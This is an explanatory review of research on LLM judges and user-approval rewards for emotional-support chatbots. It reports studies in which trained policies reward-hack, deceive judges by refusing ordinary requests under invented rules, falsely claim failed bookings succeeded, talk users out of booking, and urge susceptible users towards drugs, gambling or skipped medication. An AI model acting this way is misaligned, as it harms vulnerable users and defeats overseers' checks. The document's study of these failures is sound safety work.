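The conversations in these studies are short. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its 118 cases have six sessions each. Some come from textbooks and other published examples, and others are synthetic. The judge receives a summary of the earlier sessions and the latest part of the conversation, and must pick out the counsellor's original reply.

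Ten language models wrote the competing replies, with instructions to subtly include one of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. In one task, the judge chooses between the original and one flawed reply, so random choice would score 50%. In the other, it has to pick the original over four flawed replies, so random choice would score 20%.

| Model | Against one flawed reply | Against four flawed replies |
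|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 78.6% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B as judge | 65.1% | 40.0% |

Zhou and colleagues take the lower scores in the last column as a sign that paired comparisons overestimate how well these models capture counsellors' preferences. But much of the drop is expected, because a model that gets 86.5% of comparisons right would get four independent ones right only 56% of the time. The 67% here is higher than that. The harder task is still more relevant to training, because GRPO also compares replies in groups.

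The models recognised immediate faults, such as judging the client or not listening, more easily than worsening problems or loss of hope. This is a serious weakness in a reward for therapy, because the worst effects of a reply may appear weeks later. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its score against four replies from 62.7% to 57.8%, while supplying relevant CBT material raised it to 65.8%.

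Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them, so the intended answers are mostly sound. But the originals all come from the source cases, while language models prompted to write badly produced the flawed replies. A judge's score may therefore depend partly on which writing style the judge favours. The benchmark also doesn't include replies from a policy trained to score well with the judge being tested.

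### When experts share a rubric but not a view

The CBT practitioners agreed because one reply in each pair was designed to be worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented users with problems such as psychosis, substance use and suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists had the same instructions and a calibrated *rubric*, a list of criteria with a scale for each, covering eight aspects of safety and quality.

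The psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. This statistic is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects differences between responses rather than between raters. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a reliable reward matters most. The psychiatrists' average ratings also differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

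In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists explained their approach coherently. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the ratings hides a real disagreement about good care. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but the study shows that experts using the same rubric may still apply different standards. This explains why experts can agree that a reply contains a question but disagree about whether the reply is good.

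Averaging can also distort a reward. Suppose a reply that sends the user straight to a crisis line gets 5 from one psychiatrist and 2 from another, and a reply that keeps the user talking gets 2 and 5. Both average 3.5. If a vaguer reply that does a little of both gets 4 from each, it has the highest average and training will favour it, although neither psychiatrist thinks it is the best. A single score from an LLM judge also depends on how much weight each approach gets, and the developer may not know which one counts for more.

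Even experts who agree may be wrong about what a user will find helpful. *Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reply can score well on a rubric and still feel hollow, and calls this "hallucinated empathy". Its example is a model that keeps saying it is sorry to hear about a problem and that the situation must be hard. Every such message could get full marks on a rubric about acknowledging feelings, while the user steadily loses interest.

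This is plausible, but Ye and colleagues argue for it without measuring it. Their remedy simulates the user's reaction to each candidate reply, then has a reward model rank the candidates and explain what went wrong. On EmoHarbor, a test that scores support from 1 to 5, this raised three models' scores by only 0.05 to 0.17 over their untrained versions, while ordinary GRPO lowered all three by between 0.01 and 0.40. Their method also makes the reward depend on a simulated user, with the problems that earlier experiments found.

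### A small judge as the reward

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of what can happen when a policy trains on a judge's scores. The task was to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, not to give support. The policy and the judge were separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. For each context, the policy wrote 16 candidate replies. The judge compared each one with the person's actual reply and gave it up to one point for similar meaning and up to one point for including all the same information.

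The researchers also trained versions without a judge, by making the real replies more probable. They then measured how probable each version made real replies it had not trained on. They also asked two people to choose between its reply and the real one in 100 conversations. In the "fit" column, numbers closer to zero are better. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about 50% of the time.

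| Training | Final reward (maximum 2) | Fit to real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation | | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge, no thinking | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with thinking | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of real replies, with thinking | | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose steadily throughout training, while the policies became worse at the task. The model won more than a third of the human comparisons before training and none after training on the judge's scores. The trained policies also assigned lower probability to the real replies, but this is much weaker evidence because entropy collapse could have had the same effect.

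Letting the policy think before replying raised the reward but worsened the fit. When the researchers rewarded thinking only for making the real reply more probable, it helped. Thinking therefore seems to have made the policy better at whatever the reward encouraged.

The policies learned to write very long replies, repeat affirmations, restate details, ask unnecessary questions and sometimes offer several possible answers at once. These habits are consistent with the reward, because its completeness criterion checks that a reply covers the real answer but doesn't penalise anything extra. Suppose someone says they missed the bus and the real answer is "Oh no, were you late?" A long reply that sympathises, asks whether they were late, offers a lift and discusses the weather can earn full marks for completeness. Gandhi and colleagues tried filters and a reward based on length, but the policy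 learned other exploits.

They had checked the judge beforehand. They tried four criteria on 50 examples with human ratings and dropped two, intention and style, because even Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had correlations with people of only about 0.35. On the two criteria they kept, Opus had correlations above 0.5 with people, and the small judge had correlations above 0.5 with Opus. This chain is weaker than it looks. If $a$ is the correlation between the small judge and Opus, and $b$ the correlation between Opus and people, the correlation between the small judge and people can lie anywhere in the range

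$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

When both correlations are 0.5, the third can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Its true value was probably well above −0.5, but the published correlations don't establish that.

The results don't transfer directly to emotional support. Repeated affirmation is odd between colleagues discussing lunch, but a grieving person may want some of it. The judge was easy to exploit even though it could compare each reply with a real answer, which judges of empathy usually can't do. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers considered too expensive to train with, so a stronger judge might have prevented these particular habits.

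### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring makes a safer reward. They used general instructions, such as requests for essays, rather than supportive dialogue. Their "gold-standard" judge, the large model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

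Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the large judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies on the small judges' scores and used the large judge to check the results. The table shows each judge's agreement with the large judge on a fixed set of answers (out of 100), alongside what happened in training.

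| Small judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitating the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low while the training reward rose |
| Reasoning, 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, full method | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
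| Reasoning, 8B, full method | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement on the fixed set predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed most closely with the large judge, but policies trained with it still hacked the reward. The 4B reasoning judge agreed less closely, but the large judge rated its policies highly. Policies trained with larger non-reasoning judges peaked higher and started hacking later. A KL penalty did not prevent hacking.

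Liu and colleagues read the answers from policies trained with reasoning judges and found that the policies had learned to deceive both the training judge and the separate judge used to check it. The usual test for reward hacking misses this, because the two judges' scores rose together. In the main example, the policy refused ordinary requests, invented rules that forbade them and added text saying the refusal was correct. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected from this policy did this. The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, and several stricter versions failed to stop them.

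The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, even though it was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Policies trained from other starting models did not score as well.

The reasoning judges had learned from the large judge and probably picked up its mistakes along with its standards. That would explain why the large judge overrated the policies trained with them so much. It would also mean that high agreement with another language model can make a reward look more trustworthy than it is, because the two judges share some mistakes. Reasoning may still be useful in a judge, but these policies looked successful only as long as no one read their responses.

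### Which weakness a policy finds first

Every judge has weaknesses, and a developer would like to know which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that it depends on the policy as well as the judge. A policy can learn to exploit a weakness only if it sometimes writes the kind of reply that the judge overrates. They call the expected number of wrongly rewarded replies per training step the *exposure*:

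$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A pattern in a policy's replies earns about $Npf$ undeserved rewards per step, where $N$ is the number of replies per step, $p$ is the share of them that contain the pattern, and $f$ is the share of replies with the pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. At 256 replies per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of replies and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3 undeserved rewards. A pattern that appears in 4% of replies and that the judge wrongly accepts half the time earns about 5.1, so the policy should exploit that pattern first, even though the judge catches it more often.

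Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer that had fooled judges in earlier work. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, but in only six did that pattern also have the highest error rate. The researchers recorded predictions before training for ten further runs, and nine were correct.

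On the hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but it exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one. This matters to developers choosing a judge, because the more accurate one was more easily fooled by patterns that the policy produced.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. With GRPO's usual scaling and eight replies per group, an accepted reply gets an advantage of

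$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts 20%, the advantage is about 1.9, and if it accepts 64%, the advantage is 0.7. When good answers are rare, a bad answer that gets through therefore has much more influence on the policy.

These experiments used one small policy, which almost never produced the worthless answers on its own, so the researchers had to add them to its initial training data. Versions without these additions showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first weakness exploited. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

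The idea probably applies to emotional support, though nobody has tested it there. Supportive models already produce a lot of warm agreement. If a policy endorses the user's view in 30% of its replies and the judge wrongly approves a tenth of those endorsements, the exposure is about 7.7 per step, higher than in either example above. A support judge's most dangerous weakness may therefore be a slight tendency to overrate a common kind of reply, which a test with strange or nonsensical replies would miss.

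### Why accuracy on a fixed set isn't enough

A test on a fixed set of replies measures a judge's average performance on that set. Training a chatbot with the judge changes which replies the judge scores, and it favours replies that score well, including those the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge scores every reply correctly except for one type, which it always overrates. If that type makes up 0.1% of the test set, the judge is 99.9% accurate. A policy that writes this type equally often and generates 256 replies per training step will produce one about every four steps. Each time, the undeserved high score makes similar replies more likely. Once they make up 10% of the policy's output, the judge is only 90% accurate on the replies it receives, and if they make up all of it, the judge is always wrong. Its accuracy on the original test set is still 99.9%.

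A larger test set would help only if it included the replies that the policy later learns to write, and some of those may not exist yet because no person or untrained model would write them. Retesting the judge on the policy's own replies during training is more informative, provided that people check some of them. Accuracy on the fixed set still has some value, since a better judge may allow more useful training before the replies start getting worse.

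Human checks will be harder for emotional support than in these experiments. Anyone who read the invented refusals or the rambling replies could see that something was wrong. A policy that had learned to endorse users' complaints would write fluent, kind messages, and the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often missed such endorsements.

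## Training on simulated users' approval in therapy-like conversations

Someone who reads a sample of a chatbot's conversations has a fair chance of noticing that it endorses whatever users say, but a much smaller chance if it does this with only two users in a hundred. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early controlled demonstration that training on approval can produce a chatbot that is selective in this way. The reward imitated a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user, a signal that some companies already train on because it is free to collect.

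### Four settings

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model with prior safety training, in four settings. In the first experiments, every simulated user could be led to approve of a harmful or dishonest reply.

| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit or temptation | To encourage it |
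| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error message | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to put the user off booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as take up smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | Users with four different political outlooks ask about contested topics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

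Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations, except for some in action-advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In an example from the 2025 conference version of the paper, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model suggests that the patient take a break and trust their gut. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

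### The therapy-like conversations

Therapy-talk covers 12 topics, including drinking, gambling, overspending, theft and violence. For each topic, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,200 opening situations for each of two kinds of user, or 76,800 in all. Each situation has a message of a few sentences and a profile giving the user's name, age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. The traits of *susceptible* users (the paper calls them "gameable") imply that they are gullible or depend too much on the chatbot, while those of *ordinary* users imply that they make their own decisions.

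The policy's instructions say that it is part of a therapy app and is there to help its patient. It receives the profile, presented as notes from earlier conversations, followed by the user's message. It writes one reply, and the conversation ends. The policy receives no label showing which users are susceptible or what they will approve of.

Another language model, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplies the approval by rating the reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. Its prompt says what the user wants. In conversations about overspending, a susceptible user wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and an ordinary user wants to hear that they shouldn't. Both kinds of user dislike refusals and scripted replies. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability $P(k)$ that the model assigns to each:

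$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

If the model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 6, the reward is the weighted average, 7.2. In SAGE, by contrast, simulated users report an emotion.

Each round of training collected 160 conversations. The ten rated highest counted as thumbs up, and the ten rated lowest counted as thumbs down. The policy then trained on these 20 with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only individual replies marked good or bad. That suits data from real products, where users seldom compare two replies to the same message. The researchers repeated this until the reward stopped rising and kept the version with the highest reward, as a company probably would.

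### Which users got the harmful replies

Williams and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of user. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share fell to 2%, the smallest they report, so 2% isn't a threshold. Their blog post about the study, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, says that the amount of harmful behaviour towards susceptible users hardly depended on how many there were.

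In one pair of conversations, a policy trained with 10% susceptible users changed its advice about taking methamphetamine when the user's character traits changed. The user, a restaurant owner, has stayed off the drug for three days, but he is exhausted and thinks a small dose would get him through the week. When his profile said that he depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, the policy told him to take it. The researchers then changed only his traits, to say that he was open to other ways of managing stress, and the same policy praised him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

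Half the simulated users were susceptible. Telling the policy that a user is gullible may seem to make these users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other differences between the two groups.

| Difference between the groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly obvious wording in the message, no profile | The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than with gullible traits |
| Subtle wording in the message, no profile | It struggled with one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns |
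| Favourite colour in the profile, red for susceptible users and blue for the others | It learned faster than with gullible traits |
| None at the start, so that only later messages differ | 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, and 20% of those with ordinary users |

The colour result is the most informative because a liking for red has nothing to do with vulnerability. The model still learned to target users who liked red, since this predicted who would reward encouragement. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning, because safety-trained models tend to be careful with gullible people. If so, deleting notes about vulnerability from a chatbot's memory wouldn't prevent targeting as long as anything else about a user predicted their ratings.

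GPT-4o-mini labelled replies as harmful or not, and it probably missed some harmful ones. On the most dangerous topics, the share of replies labelled harmful reached 100% in these variations. On milder topics such as overspending, GPT-4o-mini labelled encouragement as harmful only if it detected that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that this limited the overall rate to about 85%.

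### Why an average reward produces targeting

It may seem that a reward averaged over all users should protect the minority, because the other 98% reward good advice. It would if the policy had to treat everyone alike. Let $p$ be the share of susceptible users, $a$ the kind of reply that ordinary users get, and $b$ the kind that susceptible users get. The average reward is

$$\bar r = (1-p)\,r_{\text{ordinary}}(a) + p\,r_{\text{susceptible}}(b)$$

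If the policy can tell the groups apart, it can set $a$ and $b$ separately. Changing $b$ affects only the second term, so the best $b$ is whatever susceptible users rate most highly. As long as $p$ is above zero, making it smaller reduces the gain but doesn't change which reply is best.

In an invented example, 98 ordinary users and 2 susceptible ones ask whether to give in to a temptation. Ordinary users rate a cautious reply 8 and an encouraging one 2, while susceptible users rate them 3 and 9.

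| Policy | Ordinary users' rating | Susceptible users' rating | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Cautious with ordinary users, encouraging with susceptible ones | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

The third policy has the highest average rating, by 0.12, so a developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement. Splitting the ratings by type of user would make the policy look even better, because the two users it harms have gone from the least satisfied to the most satisfied.

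Training could reach the third policy from one that is cautious with nearly everyone. A batch of 160 conversations will include about three susceptible users. They rate cautious replies at 3, so their conversations will be among the ten that count as thumbs down. This means 2% of the users supply about 30% of the negative examples, and training makes caution less likely for people with profiles like theirs. Occasionally, the policy will give one of them a more encouraging reply. If the user rates it 9, it scores above the 8s from ordinary users and counts as thumbs up. Ordinary users rate encouraging replies at 2, so those count as thumbs down. Because the policy's replies depend on its whole input, including the profile, these updates gradually tie encouragement to whatever the susceptible users' profiles have in common.

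GRPO would produce the same result in a different way. It compares only responses to the same message, so the ratings of the 98 ordinary users never count against encouraging a susceptible one. Having more ordinary users only makes comparisons of responses to susceptible users less frequent.

The policy can increase its average reward by encouraging users who are only probably susceptible. If a user is susceptible with probability $q$, an encouraging reply earns $9q + 2(1-q)$ on average and a cautious one earns $3q + 8(1-q)$, so encouragement earns more whenever $q$ is above one half. Suppose both susceptible users in the example mention a recent divorce, and so does one ordinary user. Then $q$ is two-thirds for anyone who mentions a divorce, and the policy earns the most by encouraging all three. Treating ordinary users as susceptible in this way would explain why 20% of them got harmful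 replies when the opening messages were identical. Williams and colleagues expect that figure to change with the share of susceptible users.

According to the blog post, the number of susceptible users in the training data probably matters more than their share. If 2% of a company's million rated conversations came from susceptible users, it would have 20,000 such conversations, far more than these experiments needed.

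In the invented example, every rating accurately reflects what the user approved of. Under the definitions used earlier, the reward is misspecified, and measuring approval more accurately wouldn't fix it.

### Adding safety data

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. The researchers used two public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe replies. They labelled the preferred replies good and the others bad. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

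A likely reason is that the two kinds of data don't conflict. A policy can learn to refuse the dangerous requests in a safety dataset and still encourage a dependent user to gamble, because the safety data contains no such users. In the same way, the policy could satisfy both ordinary and susceptible users by treating them differently.

### Filtering with an LLM judge

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and remove the harmful ones. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale on which anything rated above 2 was removed. They also used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and they failed in two ways.

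In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge filtered out most harmful replies, so the policy trained mostly on harmless or borderline conversations. The policy still became harmful, and by the end of training in therapy-talk, the judge was rejecting nearly all of its replies. Williams and colleagues think the policy extrapolated. For example, one reply might firmly advise against gambling while another says the decision is up to the user. Both would pass the filter, but a susceptible user would rate the second more highly. Training on enough such pairs makes the policy more permissive in general, and it may go well beyond any example it trained on. If this explanation is right, removing harmful examples isn't enough, and developers would also have to check that users don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

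The same judge could screen a finished chatbot's replies. In therapy-talk it would catch most of the harmful ones, but that would mean blocking almost everything the chatbot said to susceptible users.

In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour. In booking-assistance, the clearest case, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy began to talk users out of booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll describes a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The policy replies that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. A user told that a failed booking had succeeded would soon find out, but one who decided against the festival might never learn that the booking had failed. The judge could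 see the error messages, and its instructions gave hiding them as an example of deception.

Carroll compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, because the reward for misleading users remains after a filter blocks one way of doing it. When an audience member suggested leaving susceptible users out of the training data, he thought the idea might have merit, since the policy's written reasoning sometimes identified the traits that made a user susceptible. Testing this would be a natural next experiment, though the colour result suggests that the filter should be based on how users give ratings as well as on whether they seem vulnerable.

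### Tests that missed the change

The researchers gave the trained models two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user says they like it or wrote it. The toxicity test has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each, and measures how often the completions are toxic.

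Policies trained with only susceptible users in therapy-talk or political-questions scored slightly worse on these tests than the original model. When 2% of the users in therapy-talk were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original's. In action-advice, sycophancy fell as the harmful behaviour increased. Adding safety data improved the therapy-talk policy's scores but left most of its harmful behaviour in place, so a developer relying on the tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

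The tests missed the change because none of their prompts resembles a message from a dependent user with a gambling problem. When a reader of the blog post asked about this, the reply was that adding the susceptible users' traits to the test prompts would probably reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. That seems right, but the tester has to know which traits to add. Testing with the training prompts avoids this problem, though only the company that trained the chatbot has them.

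The researchers asked a trained policy to write down its goals before replying, although it had never done this in training. Its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the researchers used a profile in which thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The policy still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts, and in one of them its written reasoning was that the doctors were wrong. In a few attempts with other profiles, its reasoning mentioned exploiting the user's vulnerability. Prior research has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so neither the claims of benefit nor the mentions of exploitation are strong evidence of why the policy behaved as it did.

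### What the simulation can establish

The main objection to the study is that Williams and colleagues created the problem they found. They decided which users were susceptible, wrote that into the profiles, and told the rating model that these users wanted encouragement, as Carroll openly says. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people would approve of such replies. It shows that if a small group gives approval in this way and anything in the policy's input identifies them, the policy can learn to exploit the connection. Williams and colleagues argue that some real users surely reward validation they will later regret. That is hard to dispute, but a real person who wants to quit gambling may react to encouragement less predictably than a model following a one-line description.

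Some other details of the setup make harmful behaviour more likely than it would be in practice. The booking tool always fails. In action-advice, users who go ahead with the risky action always enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. In therapy-talk, the conversation ends after one reply, so the user never comes back to complain. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns.

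They decided against an experiment with real users because of the cost and ethical problems. Instead, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. That supports the general worry about training on human approval, but those annotators weren't asking for help with their own lives.

The models are also old and small by current standards. Llama 3 dates from early 2024, and companies have changed their safety training since then.

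### An extension with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained eleven models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half the users in each setting were susceptible. In action-advice, the only sign of this was that their messages sounded as if they wanted validation. The researchers trained with GRPO and used one language model to supply the approval and a different one to measure harm. Their main measure is the gap between how far a policy encourages harmful behaviour in susceptible users and how far it does so in others. (For political questions, it is the gap in agreement with the user's politics.)

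The table shows how the largest gap during training correlated with three properties of the models. A negative number means that models with more of the property targeted susceptible users less.

| Setting | Model size | General capability | Safety score on a sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Action-advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

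The targeting appeared again with a different algorithm, but not in every model. The larger models showed little of it in therapy-talk, but more than the smaller models in the other two settings. The result for action-advice is surprising because its users, like those in therapy-talk, ask a chatbot about harmful behaviour.

To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step to make it more like therapy-talk. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones, as in therapy-talk, only after the researchers had also described the users' vulnerability in the prompt and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be better at detecting cues in both the prompt and the users' writing style. They become more careful when told that they are therapists with a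 vulnerable patient, but they also learn faster that a certain tone of message comes before high ratings for encouragement. This is a concern for general-purpose chatbots, because people ask them for emotional support in conversations that nobody has labelled as therapy.

Larger size alone didn't prevent large gaps in therapy-talk. Two models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training developed them, while safety-trained models of the same size developed small gaps or none. The researchers also couldn't predict the outcome from a model's first replies. Three safety-trained Qwen models began with no gap, but the smallest of them, with four billion parameters, ended up with a larger gap than much smaller models.

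These results are milder than those of Williams and colleagues, whose 27-billion-parameter model still became harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the algorithm explains the difference. GRPO compares a few replies to the same message (five in their experiments) and can reinforce only behavior that appears in them. The earlier method picks the most extreme ratings from 160 conversations, so one unusual reply can enter the training data. This explanation is plausible, but they trained only with GRPO, and for only 600 messages per run. Longer training might have made the larger models harmful.

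They also found that safe replies could please susceptible users. In therapy-talk, the degree of harmful encouragement explained only about 5% of the variation in these users' ratings. Cautionary phrases lowered the ratings, and asking the user questions raised them. The invented example above allows only cautious and encouraging replies. If a warm, curious reply earned 8.5 from a susceptible user, encouragement would add just 0.5, and a policy that rarely wrote encouraging replies might never learn that they score higher.

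That depends on whether the simulated ratings are realistic, and there is reason to doubt it. When a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the same replies from the users' point of view, its ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the originals and came within one point of them only 12% of the time. The two models' harm ratings agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Three human annotators (the researchers themselves) also broadly agreed with the harm scores, although they rated the advice as somewhat more harmful than the language model did. Language models can therefore identify harmful replies fairly consistently, but they disagree about how much a vulnerable person would like a reply, which is the judgment both studies used as the reward.

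## Engagement and approval signals in released chatbots

A company with a released chatbot can record whether users answer a reply, ask for a different one, press a heart or come back the next day, so it doesn't need a simulator to guess how much they will like a reply. These signals come from people with concerns of their own, but they measure only engagement or approval. Accounts from three companies show what can happen when such signals are used as rewards.

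### Chai's reward for engagement

Chai is an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its developers wanted the bots to be entertaining, and assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it for longer and return more often. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how they built a reward on this assumption.

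The developers turned users' ordinary behaviour into yes-or-no *pseudo-labels* because paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive. The continuation label marks a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages; a threshold of two worked best. The retry label marks a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. A third label uses the one-to-four-star ratings that the app requests for 5% of replies.

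A small language model, GPT-2, learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation and the reply. The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model tuned on novels, then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The reward model never changed the chatbot's parameters. This limits how far the system can exploit the reward, because the app can only send a reply that is among the four candidates. A reply that the chatbot writes 1% of the time can reach users at most about 4% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning could make it the usual reply.

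In the main test, groups of about 10,000 new users talked to different versions of the chatbot for thirty days. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
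| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 100 of every 1,000 users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase brings that to about 130. The paper's summary says the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which raised retention by more than 30%. But the largest increase in conversation length in its tables is 51%, from a different test, and the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The reward that lengthened conversations most also did least for retention, so one measure of engagement can be a poor predictor of another.

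Irvine and colleagues measured engagement and found that more people returned on day 30, but they didn't ask whether people felt better or whether some wished they used the app less. The continuation label would also be a strange reward for emotional support, because it counts the last replies of every conversation as failures. If Dana, in the invented example, works out what to say to her sister, thanks the chatbot and goes to bed, the reply that helped her most may be among those counted as failures.

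### Meta's reward for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to get more hearts, partly because hearts predicted retention better than thumbs up did. New users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The link is weak, since 10 points is a large difference when users heart only about 0.1% of replies. It may also arise because people who already like the chatbot are more likely both to press hearts and to return.

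The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. It was trained on a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. But none of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well P[Love] works as a reward.

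The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and only the weight on P[Love] differed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
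| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies, and it provides no information about users who pressed nothing. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

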